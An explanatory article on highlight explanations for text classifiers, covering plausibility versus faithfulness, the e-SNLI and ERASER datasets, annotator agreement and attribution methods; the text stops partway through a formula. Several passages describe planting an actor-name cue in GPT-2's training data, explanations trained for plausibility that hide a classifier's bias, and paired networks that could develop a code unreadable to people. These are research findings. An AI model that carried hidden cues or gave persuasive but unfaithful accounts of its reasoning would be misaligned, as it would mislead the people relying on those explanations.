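# Highlighted Text as Explanation: e-SNLI, ERASER and Neuron Descriptions

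## Highlights as explanations: the basic ideas

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Many NLP programs are classifiers, which take in a text and return one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The strongest classifiers are neural networks, and the reason for each label they return is spread over a very large number of learned values that no one can read directly. One of the simplest ways to explain a label is a *highlight*, a subset of the input's words, phrases or sentences.

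Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey of 65 datasets of human explanations, use a short and angry film review as an example. Put an actor's name into it, and it might read:

> This Steven Seagal film is horrendous, and I'm not going to waste any more words on it.

The label is "negative". A label that a dataset records as the correct answer is called the *gold label*, and a model's prediction can differ from it. A reader who has to justify the label by highlighting text will almost certainly mark "horrendous", and may also mark "waste any more words on it".

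*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei et al., 2016) requires a good highlight to be short and to be enough on its own to reach nearly the same prediction as the full text. These conditions are usually called *compactness* and *sufficiency*. "Horrendous" meets both, since someone who saw only that word would still answer "negative". "Film" is just as short but isn't sufficient.

Yu and colleagues added *comprehensiveness* in 2019, which requires the highlight to contain all the evidence for the prediction. Highlighting only "horrendous" is not comprehensive, because without that word the review still ends with the writer refusing to waste words on the film, which reads as negative. A highlight that covers both passages is comprehensive, because the remaining text gives a reader very little evidence for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Marasović regard sufficiency as necessary for a valid highlight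 and comprehensiveness as optional. If a review contains "great" twice, marking one occurrence is enough to justify the prediction, but it may not show what the model used, since the model may have used the other one.

### Three questions that a highlight can answer

The same highlights on a review can mark a person's reasons for accepting the label, the words that changed a model's output, or the words where a unit inside the model was active.

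A person highlights "horrendous" because they know English and what reviews are for, and they don't need a model to do so. Collections of human highlights such as e-SNLI, in which annotators marked words in pairs of sentences, provide this kind of evidence.

To find which words explain a model's output, one has to examine the model. A language model receives a text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. A classifier then gives each possible label a probability and predicts the label with the highest one. To see which words matter, one can change the input and check how the probability changes. For example, a classifier might give the review a probability of 0.95 for "negative". Deleting "horrendous" might lower it to 0.93, while replacing Seagal with an unknown actor might lower it to 0.40. The prediction would then depend mainly on "Steven Seagal", which hardly any reader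 would mark. Because the prediction still matches the gold label, the model's accuracy on this review would not reveal the problem.

Those numbers are hypothetical, but some real classifiers behave the same way. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight, to sentences from film reviews. "Seagal" was a stronger sign of a negative review than "failure", and "Spielberg" was among the strongly positive words, along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The correlation is real in the data, since many of Spielberg's films get good reviews, but his name doesn't make a review favourable, so the classifier could misjudge a review of a bad Spielberg film.

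Anyone can look up the weights in a logistic regression, but Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied the same problem in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they trained to classify reviews. They planted the cue by swapping actors' names in the training reviews so that one name went with praise and another with criticism. Reviews with planted names made up only 0.3% of the training set. On positive test reviews, the model was right 84% of the time with the original actor's name and 54% of the time with the name that went with criticism. On negative reviews, the name that went with praise cut accuracy from 70% to 33%. In one of their examples, a viewer sits down excitedly to watch a Morgan Freeman film and dozes off at once. A person would highlight the dozing off, but a model that had learned to connect Freeman with praise could label the review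 positive, and an accurate highlight for that prediction would be his name.

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, and the number a neuron outputs at a given token is its *activation*. Researchers mark the tokens where a neuron's activation is high and use these marks to describe what the neuron responds to. The marks look just like the other highlights, but they show only where the neuron is active. A neuron that is highly active at "Seagal" may respond to surnames in any kind of text and have no influence on the sentiment label.

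Testing whether a unit influences the output requires intervening on it. Eshuijs and colleagues did this for attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another. A head in one of the later layers gave more weight to the planted names than to random ones, which by itself shows only where the head was active. They then switched off the heads that pushed hardest towards a label. Misleading names had lowered the model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, but lowered it by about 6 once these heads were off, which ties the heads' activity to the output.

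Eshuijs and colleagues also warn about the opposite case, in which a model does use the whole sentence. Information about the label may then collect at the last token, which is often a full stop. A highlight that traces internal activity back to a token could mark the full stop, even though the punctuation itself carries no sentiment.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms for distinguishing these matters come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which builds on earlier usage. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's prediction. If the classifier above relies on the actor's name, the highlight "horrendous" is plausible but unfaithful, and "Steven Seagal" is faithful but implausible.

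An explanation can be convincing but inaccurate, or accurate but unreadable. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the first failure with a separate program that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. Its output will sound right, but nothing guarantees that it describes the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same distinction to descriptions of a model's internal states and raises the possibility of the second failure. In the setup it discusses, one network turns an internal state into text and another rebuilds the state from the text. The two networks could in principle develop a private code that the second decodes without error but no human can read.

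An unfaithful explanation is more dangerous when it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the real basis for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

Researchers usually measure the plausibility of a model's highlights by how much they overlap with the words people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no amount of overlap can establish faithfulness, because people can say which words should decide the label but cannot tell from a highlight which words the model used. If they already understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write down a set of correct answers about the model's reasoning and grade explanations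 against it. Gold labels do not help either, because an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a test that starts from the correct answer brings in human expectations of what the model should have done. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) also say that agreement with human marks does not show that the model relied on the marked words.

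Usefulness cannot settle the matter any more than agreement can, because an explanation can improve people's decisions even if it misrepresents what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although every highlight is false as an account of what the model used.

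This argument is sound, but it does not show that human and model highlights usually differ. A model that has learned its task well may use the same words that people mark, and then the overlap is no accident. Someone has to test the model to find out. People sometimes know part of the answer in advance, as Eshuijs and colleagues did after planting their names, but that knowledge comes from the experiment, not from how reasonable a highlight looks.

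Making plausibility the goal can also mislead users. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describes a fictional review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A classifier wrongly labels the review negative because of the word "Iran", and changing the country to Hawaii turns the prediction positive. If training has rewarded the system for producing highlights that resemble human ones, it is encouraged to highlight "disappointed" instead. The user then sees an innocent mistake about one word and misses the bias against a country. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical problem, because the user wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it.

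More recent work suggests that the two properties can also conflict in practice. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) compared highlights made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. The pairs of phrases did best on most measures but showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human marks.

Faithfulness is less well defined than plausibility. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it always leaves out some detail, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

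Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify another problem with highlights. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and highlighted words alone do not. They may mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to support it. Suppose a classifier labels the Seagal review "negative" based on the name alone, and would do the same based on "horrendous" alone. If only "horrendous" is kept, the prediction stays the same, so the word is sufficient. If "horrendous" is deleted, the prediction also stays the same because the name remains, so the prediction does not depend on the word. Highlighting "horrendous" is therefore faithful on the second reading but not on the first. Shanklin and colleagues show that measures of the two readings can rank the same pair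 of highlights in opposite orders. They propose choosing between them according to the explanation's purpose, such as fulfilling American lenders' duty to state the principal reasons for refusing credit.

### "Highlight" or "rationale"

Many researchers call these explanations *rationales*, or *extractive rationales* after Lei and colleagues. The word entered the field through work in which human annotators marked the passages that justified their own labels, and it suits that use. Jacovi and Goldberg object to its wider use because it already refers to several different things in machine learning, and because "rationalisation" attributes a human intention to the selection of words, which may have nothing to do with how the model works. They prefer "highlight", which only describes the marked text. They accept "rationalisation" for one design, in which a model decides from the full text and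 a second step then looks for words that support the decision.

The field has not settled on a term. Wiegreffe and Marasović adopted "highlight", and Sun writes of "highlight explanations". DeYoung and colleagues use "rationale" for any snippet that supports an output. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) and Shanklin and colleagues' paper still use this older term. In fact-checking, the same thing is often called "evidence".

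### Highlights and free-text explanations

The main alternative to a highlight is a *free-text explanation*, a reason written in ordinary sentences. The difference is clearest in *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In one of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, a white race dog is running on a track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. The gold label is "contradiction". A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but the reader has to infer the conflict. The free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", states a fact that no selection of words from the two sentences could express, because neither sentence contains it.

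Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators also cannot highlight the absence of something. For example, a comment is labeled "not a personal attack" because it contains nothing offensive, so there are no words to highlight.

Highlights are much easier to test than free-text explanations. The marked words are part of the input, so an experimenter can delete them, or delete everything else, and run the model again. A free-text explanation was never in the input, so, as Sun notes, researchers have to look for indirect tests. A common one is to insert a word that changes the prediction and then check whether the new explanation mentions that word.

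## How people are asked to mark text, and how far they agree

Human highlights came into NLP as a way to reduce the training data needed. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews. A label marks a review as negative but doesn't show which of its several hundred words make it so, and a program needs many labelled reviews to learn this. Annotators already have to find the reasons in order to choose a label, so Zaidan and colleagues wanted them to mark those reasons as they read.

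They took 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative, and one of the three authors highlighted 1,800 of them, marking an average of 8.55 passages per review. This author already knew each review's label and only had to justify it. The instructions for a positive review were to highlight the most important words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film, and for a negative review, those that would put someone off. The positive examples include "The romance was enchanting", and one negative example lists a woman in peril, a confrontation and an explosion, followed by the word "yawn" three times.

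Zaidan and colleagues wanted annotators to mark enough passages in each movie review to make a convincing case, but not necessarily every relevant passage. They warned annotators that going back to a paragraph to look for more was probably too much work, and they let them skim plot summaries. An unmarked word may therefore be irrelevant, or the annotator may have skipped it even though it was good evidence.

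Annotators also mark words that are not reasons for the label. They may highlight a whole phrase for the sake of one word, or draw one long highlight over two relevant words and everything between them. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) collected highlights on 100 reviews from six new annotators and built a statistical model of how people mark text. In this model, the chance that someone marks a word depends partly on how strongly the word supports the label and partly on personal habits, such as how long the person's highlights are and whether they end at punctuation. Zaidan and Eisner found it useful to fit these habits separately for each annotator.

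The highlights helped with training. Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each training review with one highlighted passage deleted, and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. The gain is evidence that the marked words carry information about the label, but it is not evidence of what a classifier trained without the highlights would have used.

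In a separate trial with four annotators, three took roughly twice as long to choose a label and mark passages as to choose a label alone. The fourth took about four and a half times as long.

### e-SNLI: highlight first, then explain

In 2018, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues collected highlights on a much larger scale for *e-SNLI*. They started from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 labelled pairs of sentences, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The dataset was meant to explain why the relation between two sentences is one of entailment, neutrality or contradiction. No model's predictions were involved, so the highlights are reasons for the gold label.

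For e-SNLI, each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label. Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words, spelled the same way. The explanation also had to include words that were not highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues wanted it to connect the highlighted words and not just repeat them. Software in the worker's browser rejected explanations that had fewer than three tokens or copied the premise or hypothesis.

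The highlighting rule depended on the label. For entailment, the worker had to mark at least one word in the premise. In one published example, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". A worker could mark "leans over" in the premise and "touching" in the hypothesis. The dataset's explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. A person can lean over a truck without touching it, but workers were asked only to explain the label.

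For contradiction, workers had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Marking "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" satisfies the rule, and these words nearly show the conflict on their own.

For neutral pairs, workers could mark words only in the hypothesis. In the published example, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing". A worker could mark "mother" and "daughter", since the premise establishes neither. The written explanation, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", also relies on "child" and "woman", which the worker could not mark because they are in the premise. Camburu and colleagues chose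 the hypothesis-only rule to emphasise that the relation runs in one direction and to keep workers from mixing up the two sentences. The rule makes sense as an aid to writing, but the highlight on its own is an incomplete explanation because it leaves out the premise's half of the comparison.

An explanation for entailment had to justify every part of the hypothesis that doesn't appear in the premise, while one piece of evidence was enough for the other two labels. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to focus on the less obvious elements and skip whatever the two sentences share. Workers can therefore leave "truck" unmarked in the entailment example, although the entailment would fail if the man were leaning over a fence instead.

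e-SNLI reports a manual check of 1,000 random examples, with partial credit for explanations that made only some of the necessary points. The error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. These rates describe the written explanations, not the highlights. Neutral pairs had the lowest error rate, although their highlights are the hardest to defend.

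Published accounts disagree about how many explanations each e-SNLI worker wrote. Camburu and colleagues report 6,325 workers with an average of 86 explanations each. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the average as 860 and cite it as an example of a small pool of annotators dominating a dataset. The totals support the lower figure. By DeYoung and colleagues' count, e-SNLI has 549,309 training pairs with one explanation each and 19,630 validation and test pairs, for which Camburu and colleagues collected three each. That makes 608,199 explanations, or about 96 per worker (87 for the training pairs alone). An average of 860 would require more than 5.4 million. The concern about a dominant few still has some basis, because the standard deviation was 403, which means that some workers wrote far more than most of the others.

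### Units, instructions and annotators

DeYoung and colleagues included the film reviews, e-SNLI and five other datasets in ERASER. For *HateXplain* (2020), a hate speech dataset, Binny Mathew and colleagues had three annotators label each of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab and mark the passages that supported their choice. The table below combines details from Wiegreffe and Marasović's survey with DeYoung and colleagues' measurements of the training sets.

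| Dataset | Task | Unit marked | Annotators | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Positive or negative review | Any words or phrases | One of the authors | 9.4% |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | Any words | Crowdworkers | 27.3% |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge | Any words | Crowdworkers | 26.6% |
| FEVER | Checking a claim against source texts | Sentences | Crowdworkers | 20.0% |
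| MultiRC | Questions that require reading several sentences | Sentences | Crowdworkers | 17.4% |
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | Any passage | Experts | 1.3% |
| HateXplain | Hate speech, offensive or normal | Phrases | Crowdworkers | Not measured in ERASER |

The size of the unit people mark affects later comparisons with a model's highlights. Marked passages average about 31 tokens in FEVER and fewer than two in e-SNLI. If a FEVER claim gives the wrong year for an event, the person checking it marks the whole sentence that contains the right year. A model that marked only the three tokens of the date would find the relevant evidence but match only about a tenth of the human highlight.

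The wording of the instructions also affects what people mark. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, researchers have asked for words that justify, support, indicate or determine a label, or that are essential, useful or merely relevant to it. Most didn't publish their exact instructions. People mark much more text when asked for all the evidence than when asked for enough of it. In the validation data for film reviews, the ordinary highlights cover 7.5% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in other reviews from the same collection, the share was 19.1%. For Evidence Inference, it rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The annotators and texts differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but differences in the texts alone are unlikely to explain a two- or threefold increase.

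Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, used two different instructions. For sentences expressing a sentiment, annotators marked all the words they thought were evidence for their label. For CoS-E questions, they marked a word if they thought removing it would make them less confident in their answer. Jakobsen and colleagues hoped the second instruction would produce short, precise highlights. Annotators marked 33.0% of the words in the CoS-E questions, compared with 29.6% and 31.9% in the two sentiment datasets. The tasks differ too much to tell whether the instruction had an effect.

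The removal instruction resembles an erasure test, in which a researcher deletes words from the input and measures the change in a model's output. But the annotator only imagines the deletion and predicts how their own confidence would change. Even an accurate prediction would describe only the annotator's own reading.

Expert annotation is expensive. To mark the full set of evidence in clinical trial reports, DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals, who took an average of 31 minutes per article and were paid about $13 for each. Crowdworkers who marked evidence for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, took 21 minutes and received $1.50 per article. DeYoung and colleagues say they had expected the task to be quicker and had not intended to pay so little.

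For MultiRC, people marked sentences to check that each question required more than one sentence to answer, not to explain the answers. A MultiRC question can have several right answers, and ERASER turns every candidate answer into a separate item labeled "true" or "false". The highlight belongs to the question, so it is the same for right and wrong answers. It shows a reader where to look, but it can't show why a particular answer is false.

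All but one of the datasets in Wiegreffe and Marasović's 2021 survey were in English. Hate-speech researchers have since collected Portuguese highlights in HateBRXplain and word-level highlights in Telugu, Hindi and English in *X-MuTeST* (2026).

### When the annotator doubts the label

Most collections give annotators a label to justify, as e-SNLI does. This assumes that the annotator believes the label, but Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators often don't in tasks such as NLI, where people disagree about the right answer. An annotator who is unsure can only guess, or hypothesize about why someone else chose the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person, or at least asking whether the person agrees with the label.

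Jakobsen and colleagues had annotators choose their own labels because, they argue, people are bad at explaining other people's choices. They also wanted to avoid fixing a label that might fit one group's intuitions better than another's. The drawback is that highlights of the same text may support different labels.

HateXplain also has annotators choose labels themselves, but it then assigns each post a single gold label, which is sometimes doubtful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Brage Eilertsen and colleagues found that their model disagreed with the gold label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience of hate speech detection then read these 597 posts and judged 335 of the gold labels to be problematic. For instance, some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled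 "hate speech" had no clear target. The reviewers read only posts where the model and the label disagreed, so their result is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The result is still a reason for caution, because a careful highlight that supports a wrong label will mislead anyone who uses it as a standard.

### Labels that a highlight cannot justify

Annotators can't highlight an absence, so some classes, such as HateXplain's "normal" posts, have no highlights. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) uses a collection of tweets in which only the positive and negative ones have highlights, and it leaves the neutral class out of its main experiments. Jakobsen and colleagues excluded neutral sentences for a similar reason. DeYoung and colleagues also removed FEVER claims labeled "not enough information" from ERASER, but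 they don't give the lack of evidence as their reason.

Dropping these classes is sensible, but the remaining scores then cover only texts, such as positive and negative tweets, where pointing at words is a reasonable way to explain the label. A deployed classifier also has to handle the other texts, and on a social media site normal posts may well be the majority.

Neutral pairs in e-SNLI have highlights, but Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that only the written explanation justifies a neutral label, and that the highlight was just a step towards writing it. In one of their examples, the premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis has a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The worker marked "man" and "running on the sidewalk". Someone who saw only those words couldn't tell that the pair is neutral. The same words could belong to an entailment if the premise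 were about a man jogging along a city pavement, or to a contradiction if it were about a man asleep in bed. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers not to use human highlights with low sufficiency to develop or evaluate methods.

Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that researchers can't use human highlights to automatically grade a model's comprehensive highlights unless the human highlights are comprehensive too. Suppose a review contains "great" twice and an annotator marks only one. A model designed to produce comprehensive highlights marks both, and it loses points because half of its highlight has no match in the human one.

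It isn't always clear which human highlights are comprehensive. DeYoung and colleagues treated FEVER's highlights as comprehensive, while Carton and colleagues, who tested human highlights on trained models, expected them not to be. Both groups treated e-SNLI's as comprehensive, although its instructions allowed annotators to mark a single piece of evidence for two of the three labels and barred them from marking the premise for one of them. Because of these mistakes, Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend publishing the full instructions, or a screenshot of what the annotators saw, so that later users don't have to guess from a one-line description.

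### How far annotators agree

In the film-review trial, the four annotators agreed closely on the labels, each matching the dataset on 92% to 97% of the reviews. Their highlights differed more. The least thorough annotator marked 5.02 passages per review and the most thorough marked 11.36. Zaidan and colleagues used a generous standard for agreement, counting a passage as shared if another person's highlight overlapped any part of it. By this measure, the most thorough annotator had marked 80.1% of the least thorough annotator's passages, but the least thorough had marked only 39.7% of the most thorough annotator's. The two seem to have disagreed more about how many passages to mark than about what counts as a good reason.

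Annotators can mark the same words for different reasons. Zaidan and colleagues found four passages that one annotator had marked as support for a positive label and another had partly marked as support for a negative one. One begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A measure of overlap that ignored the labels would count these cases as agreement.

Later studies usually correct for chance. Most words in a long text are ones that nobody marks, so two people will agree about most of the text even if they place their highlights at random. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

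κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each mark 20 words in a text of 100, and 15 of those words are the same, they agree on 90 words: the 15 that both marked and the 75 that neither did. Observed agreement is therefore 0.90. If each had marked 20 words at random, they would have agreed on 68% of the text (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

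DeYoung and colleagues report the following values for the datasets in ERASER.

| Dataset | Kappa | Annotators per text | Texts | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 3 | 199 | Each annotator with the majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 2 | 100 | Research team with existing highlights |
| Film reviews | 0.712 | 2 | 96 | Each annotator with the majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 2 | 99 | Research team with existing highlights |
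| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 3 | 9,807 | Each annotator with the majority |
| FEVER | 0.854 | 2 | 24 | Research team with existing highlights |

DeYoung and colleagues describe agreement as high throughout, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. The highest agreement value comes from 24 texts marked by members of the research team. Agreement also varied a lot within each dataset. For CoS-E, the average was 0.619, plus or minus 0.308. Evidence Inference has no agreement value because only one medical professional read each article. DeYoung and colleagues expected experts to agree but didn't test this.

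Comparing each annotator with the majority also makes agreement look higher, because each annotator's own marks help determine that majority. If two of three annotators mark a word, two of the three (67%) agree with the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs of annotators (33%) agrees, before any correction for chance. The film reviews are an odder case because they had only two annotators. Individual annotators covered 98.9% of the majority highlight, but only 69.3% of what they marked was in it, as one would expect if "majority" here meant the words that both had marked.

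Agreement is lower for hate speech. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, for two datasets. In HateXplain, a set of English posts, it is 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. In HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, it is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights. They also divided the number of words that annotators had marked in common by the number that any of them had marked, and got averages of 0.35 and 0.67. The paper labels both averages HateBRXplain, but the lower one is presumably for HateXplain.

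Agreement may have been higher in Portuguese because the annotators were two experts rather than crowdworkers, because the task had two possible labels instead of three, or because all the comments were about politicians. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it does show that agreement on labels is a poor guide to agreement on highlights. The English annotators agreed slightly more about the words than about the labels, while the Portuguese annotators agreed more about the labels.

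### Whose reasons?

Some of the disagreement may come from who the annotators are. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited people in six groups, combining two age ranges (35 and under, and 38 and over) with three ethnicities (Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, and White or Caucasian). After exclusions, they had 744 annotators and 7,458 annotations. Six people, one from each group, labelled and highlighted each text. The researchers compared the groups' highlights only on texts where all six people had chosen the same label, so that disagreements about the label would not distort the result.

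They found systematic differences between the groups. They also compared each group's highlights with highlights computed for 16 language models, which tended to match those of older and white annotators best. Larger models were slightly more accurate, but their highlights matched people's less well, which the researchers had not expected. The finding may not carry over to newer models or other methods, because all 16 models date from 2023 or earlier and the study's two ways of computing highlights often give unrelated results.

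The groups are only approximate. Many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino or Hispanic described themselves as white in the study's own survey, and Jakobsen and colleagues replaced participants whose answers didn't match. They note that a mismatch need not be an error, since people can identify with more than one ethnicity. Each text had only one annotator per group, so a difference on any one text may be purely personal, and group differences can only be judged from the pattern over hundreds of texts.

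If the pattern holds, a plausibility score depends on who highlighted the text. A model can seem more reasonable because the annotators happened to read text the way it was trained to process it.

People also disagree when they rate a finished highlight. Muscato and colleagues showed 40 English posts with a model's highlights to five people of different ages, genders and nationalities. One post was a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts to bring the boys sandwiches, and the model had marked words such as "joining", "bring", "real" and "women". The five people rated the highlight's plausibility 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. They may have differed because the joke depends on a stereotype that no single word expresses.

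Muscato and colleagues also asked the raters to score faithfulness by judging whether the marked words had probably influenced the model. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't tell this from a highlight, so these scores are best read as a second measure of plausibility.

### What majority voting discards

When several people have marked the same text, researchers usually combine their marks by majority vote, keeping a word in the highlight only if more than half of the annotators chose it. Muscato and colleagues describe a post in HateXplain that attacks people who favour immigration and Islamic refugees. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive. They marked the following words.

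| Word | Annotator 1 (hate speech) | Annotator 2 (offensive) | Annotator 3 (hate speech) | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | yes | no | yes | kept | 0.67 |
| immigration | yes | yes | yes | kept | 1.00 |
| islamic | yes | yes | yes | kept | 1.00 |
| culture | no | yes | no | dropped | 0.33 |
| refugees | no | yes | no | dropped | 0.33 |
| idiot | no | yes | no | dropped | 0.33 |
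| liberal | yes | yes | no | kept | 0.67 |
| progressives | yes | yes | yes | kept | 1.00 |
| globalists | yes | yes | yes | kept | 1.00 |

The vote removes "idiot", the most obvious insult in the post. Only the annotator who considered the post offensive had marked the word, and that label was outvoted too. Someone who sees only the combined result cannot tell that one of the three annotators read the post differently, or which word may have led them to.

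A vote can also combine reasons given for different labels. "Liberal" stays in the final highlight because annotators 1 and 2 both marked it, but annotator 2 was explaining why the post is offensive. Only one of the two people who called the post hate speech marked the word. The final highlight still appears beside the label "hate speech", as if a majority had marked each word as a reason for that label. Here it is identical to annotator 1's highlight, but in other cases a majority highlight may not match any annotator's.

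One alternative is to keep every word that anyone marked, which here would restore "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". Another is to record the average for each word, as in the last column, so that a word marked by everyone counts for more than one marked by a single person. Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on highlights combined in these ways and generally favour the averages and other softer versions, but their results are mixed. On the Portuguese comments, one training method scored 0.716 for matching people's highlights when trained on majority highlights, and only 0.321 when trained on every word that either expert had marked. These experts agreed fairly often, so including words that only one of them marked may have added more noise than information.

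Averages also don't show which disagreements are worth keeping. If only one person in three marks a word, that person may have a perspective the other two lack, or may have marked it by accident. Muscato and colleagues regard variation as meaningful but acknowledge that some of it comes from mistakes and unreliable annotators. Telling the two apart requires each person's marks, which aren't always available. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that several datasets, including the comprehensive highlights for film reviews and BoolQ, were released with only one highlight per text, although more had been collected.

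## Computing highlights from a trained model

To find the words that a trained classifier used, researchers apply an *attribution method*, which gives each input token an importance score for one prediction. They then highlight the highest-scoring tokens, usually a fixed number or all those above a threshold. This can hide a near tie, because if two words score 0.40 and 0.39 and the limit is one word, the reader sees only the first highlighted.

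The most direct method is *leave-one-out*, which deletes one token at a time and records how much the model's output changes. It needs a separate run of the model for every token. Attention weights and gradients require much less computation, while LIME requires more because it also tests combinations of deletions.

### Attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the standard design of a classifier with attention. An encoder turns the tokens of a text into *hidden states*, one list of numbers hₜ for each position t. The attention layer computes a score sₜ for each hidden state and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

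αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then adds up the hidden states in these proportions, h = Σₜ αₜhₜ, and predicts the label from the sum. Since the model already computes these weights, making a highlight only requires marking the tokens with the largest ones.

The weight αₜ measures how much of hidden state t goes into the sum. It doesn't directly measure the importance of token t, because a hidden state also contains information from other positions. Jain and Wallace mainly studied LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and carry information forward. In an LSTM that reads in both directions, the hidden state at "film" may contain a good deal of information about the neighboring word "horrendous".

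Newer models add a practical difficulty because they have many sets of attention weights to choose from. The base version of BERT, a language model from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has its own weights. To compare highlights in the thesis introduced earlier, Sun used the weights between the first token and each other token from the most important head in the last layer.

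### Gradients

A model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The *gradient* for one of these numbers is the rate at which the output changes when the number changes slightly. *Gradient times input* multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for the token:

scoreₜ = Σᵢ eₜᵢ × ∂p/∂eₜᵢ

Here eₜᵢ is the i-th number in the embedding of token t, and p is the probability of the predicted label. A positive score means scaling up the token's embedding slightly would raise p. The gradient scores in Jain and Wallace's experiments amount to the absolute value of this sum, so a word that counts strongly against the label also scores highly.

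Gradients can miss important words when a text contains more evidence for a label than the model needs. Suppose a toy classifier measures the strength of "horrendous" and "waste" in a review, adds the two numbers and caps the result at 1. If both words have strength 1, the total is 2 and the output is 1. A slight change in either strength leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Leave-one-out also gives both words zero, because the output is still 1 after removing either word.

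*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline b that stands for an empty input, such as embeddings made of zeros, and runs in a straight line to the real input e:

scoreₜ = Σᵢ (eₜᵢ − bₜᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂p/∂eₜᵢ da, with the gradient taken at b + a(e − b)

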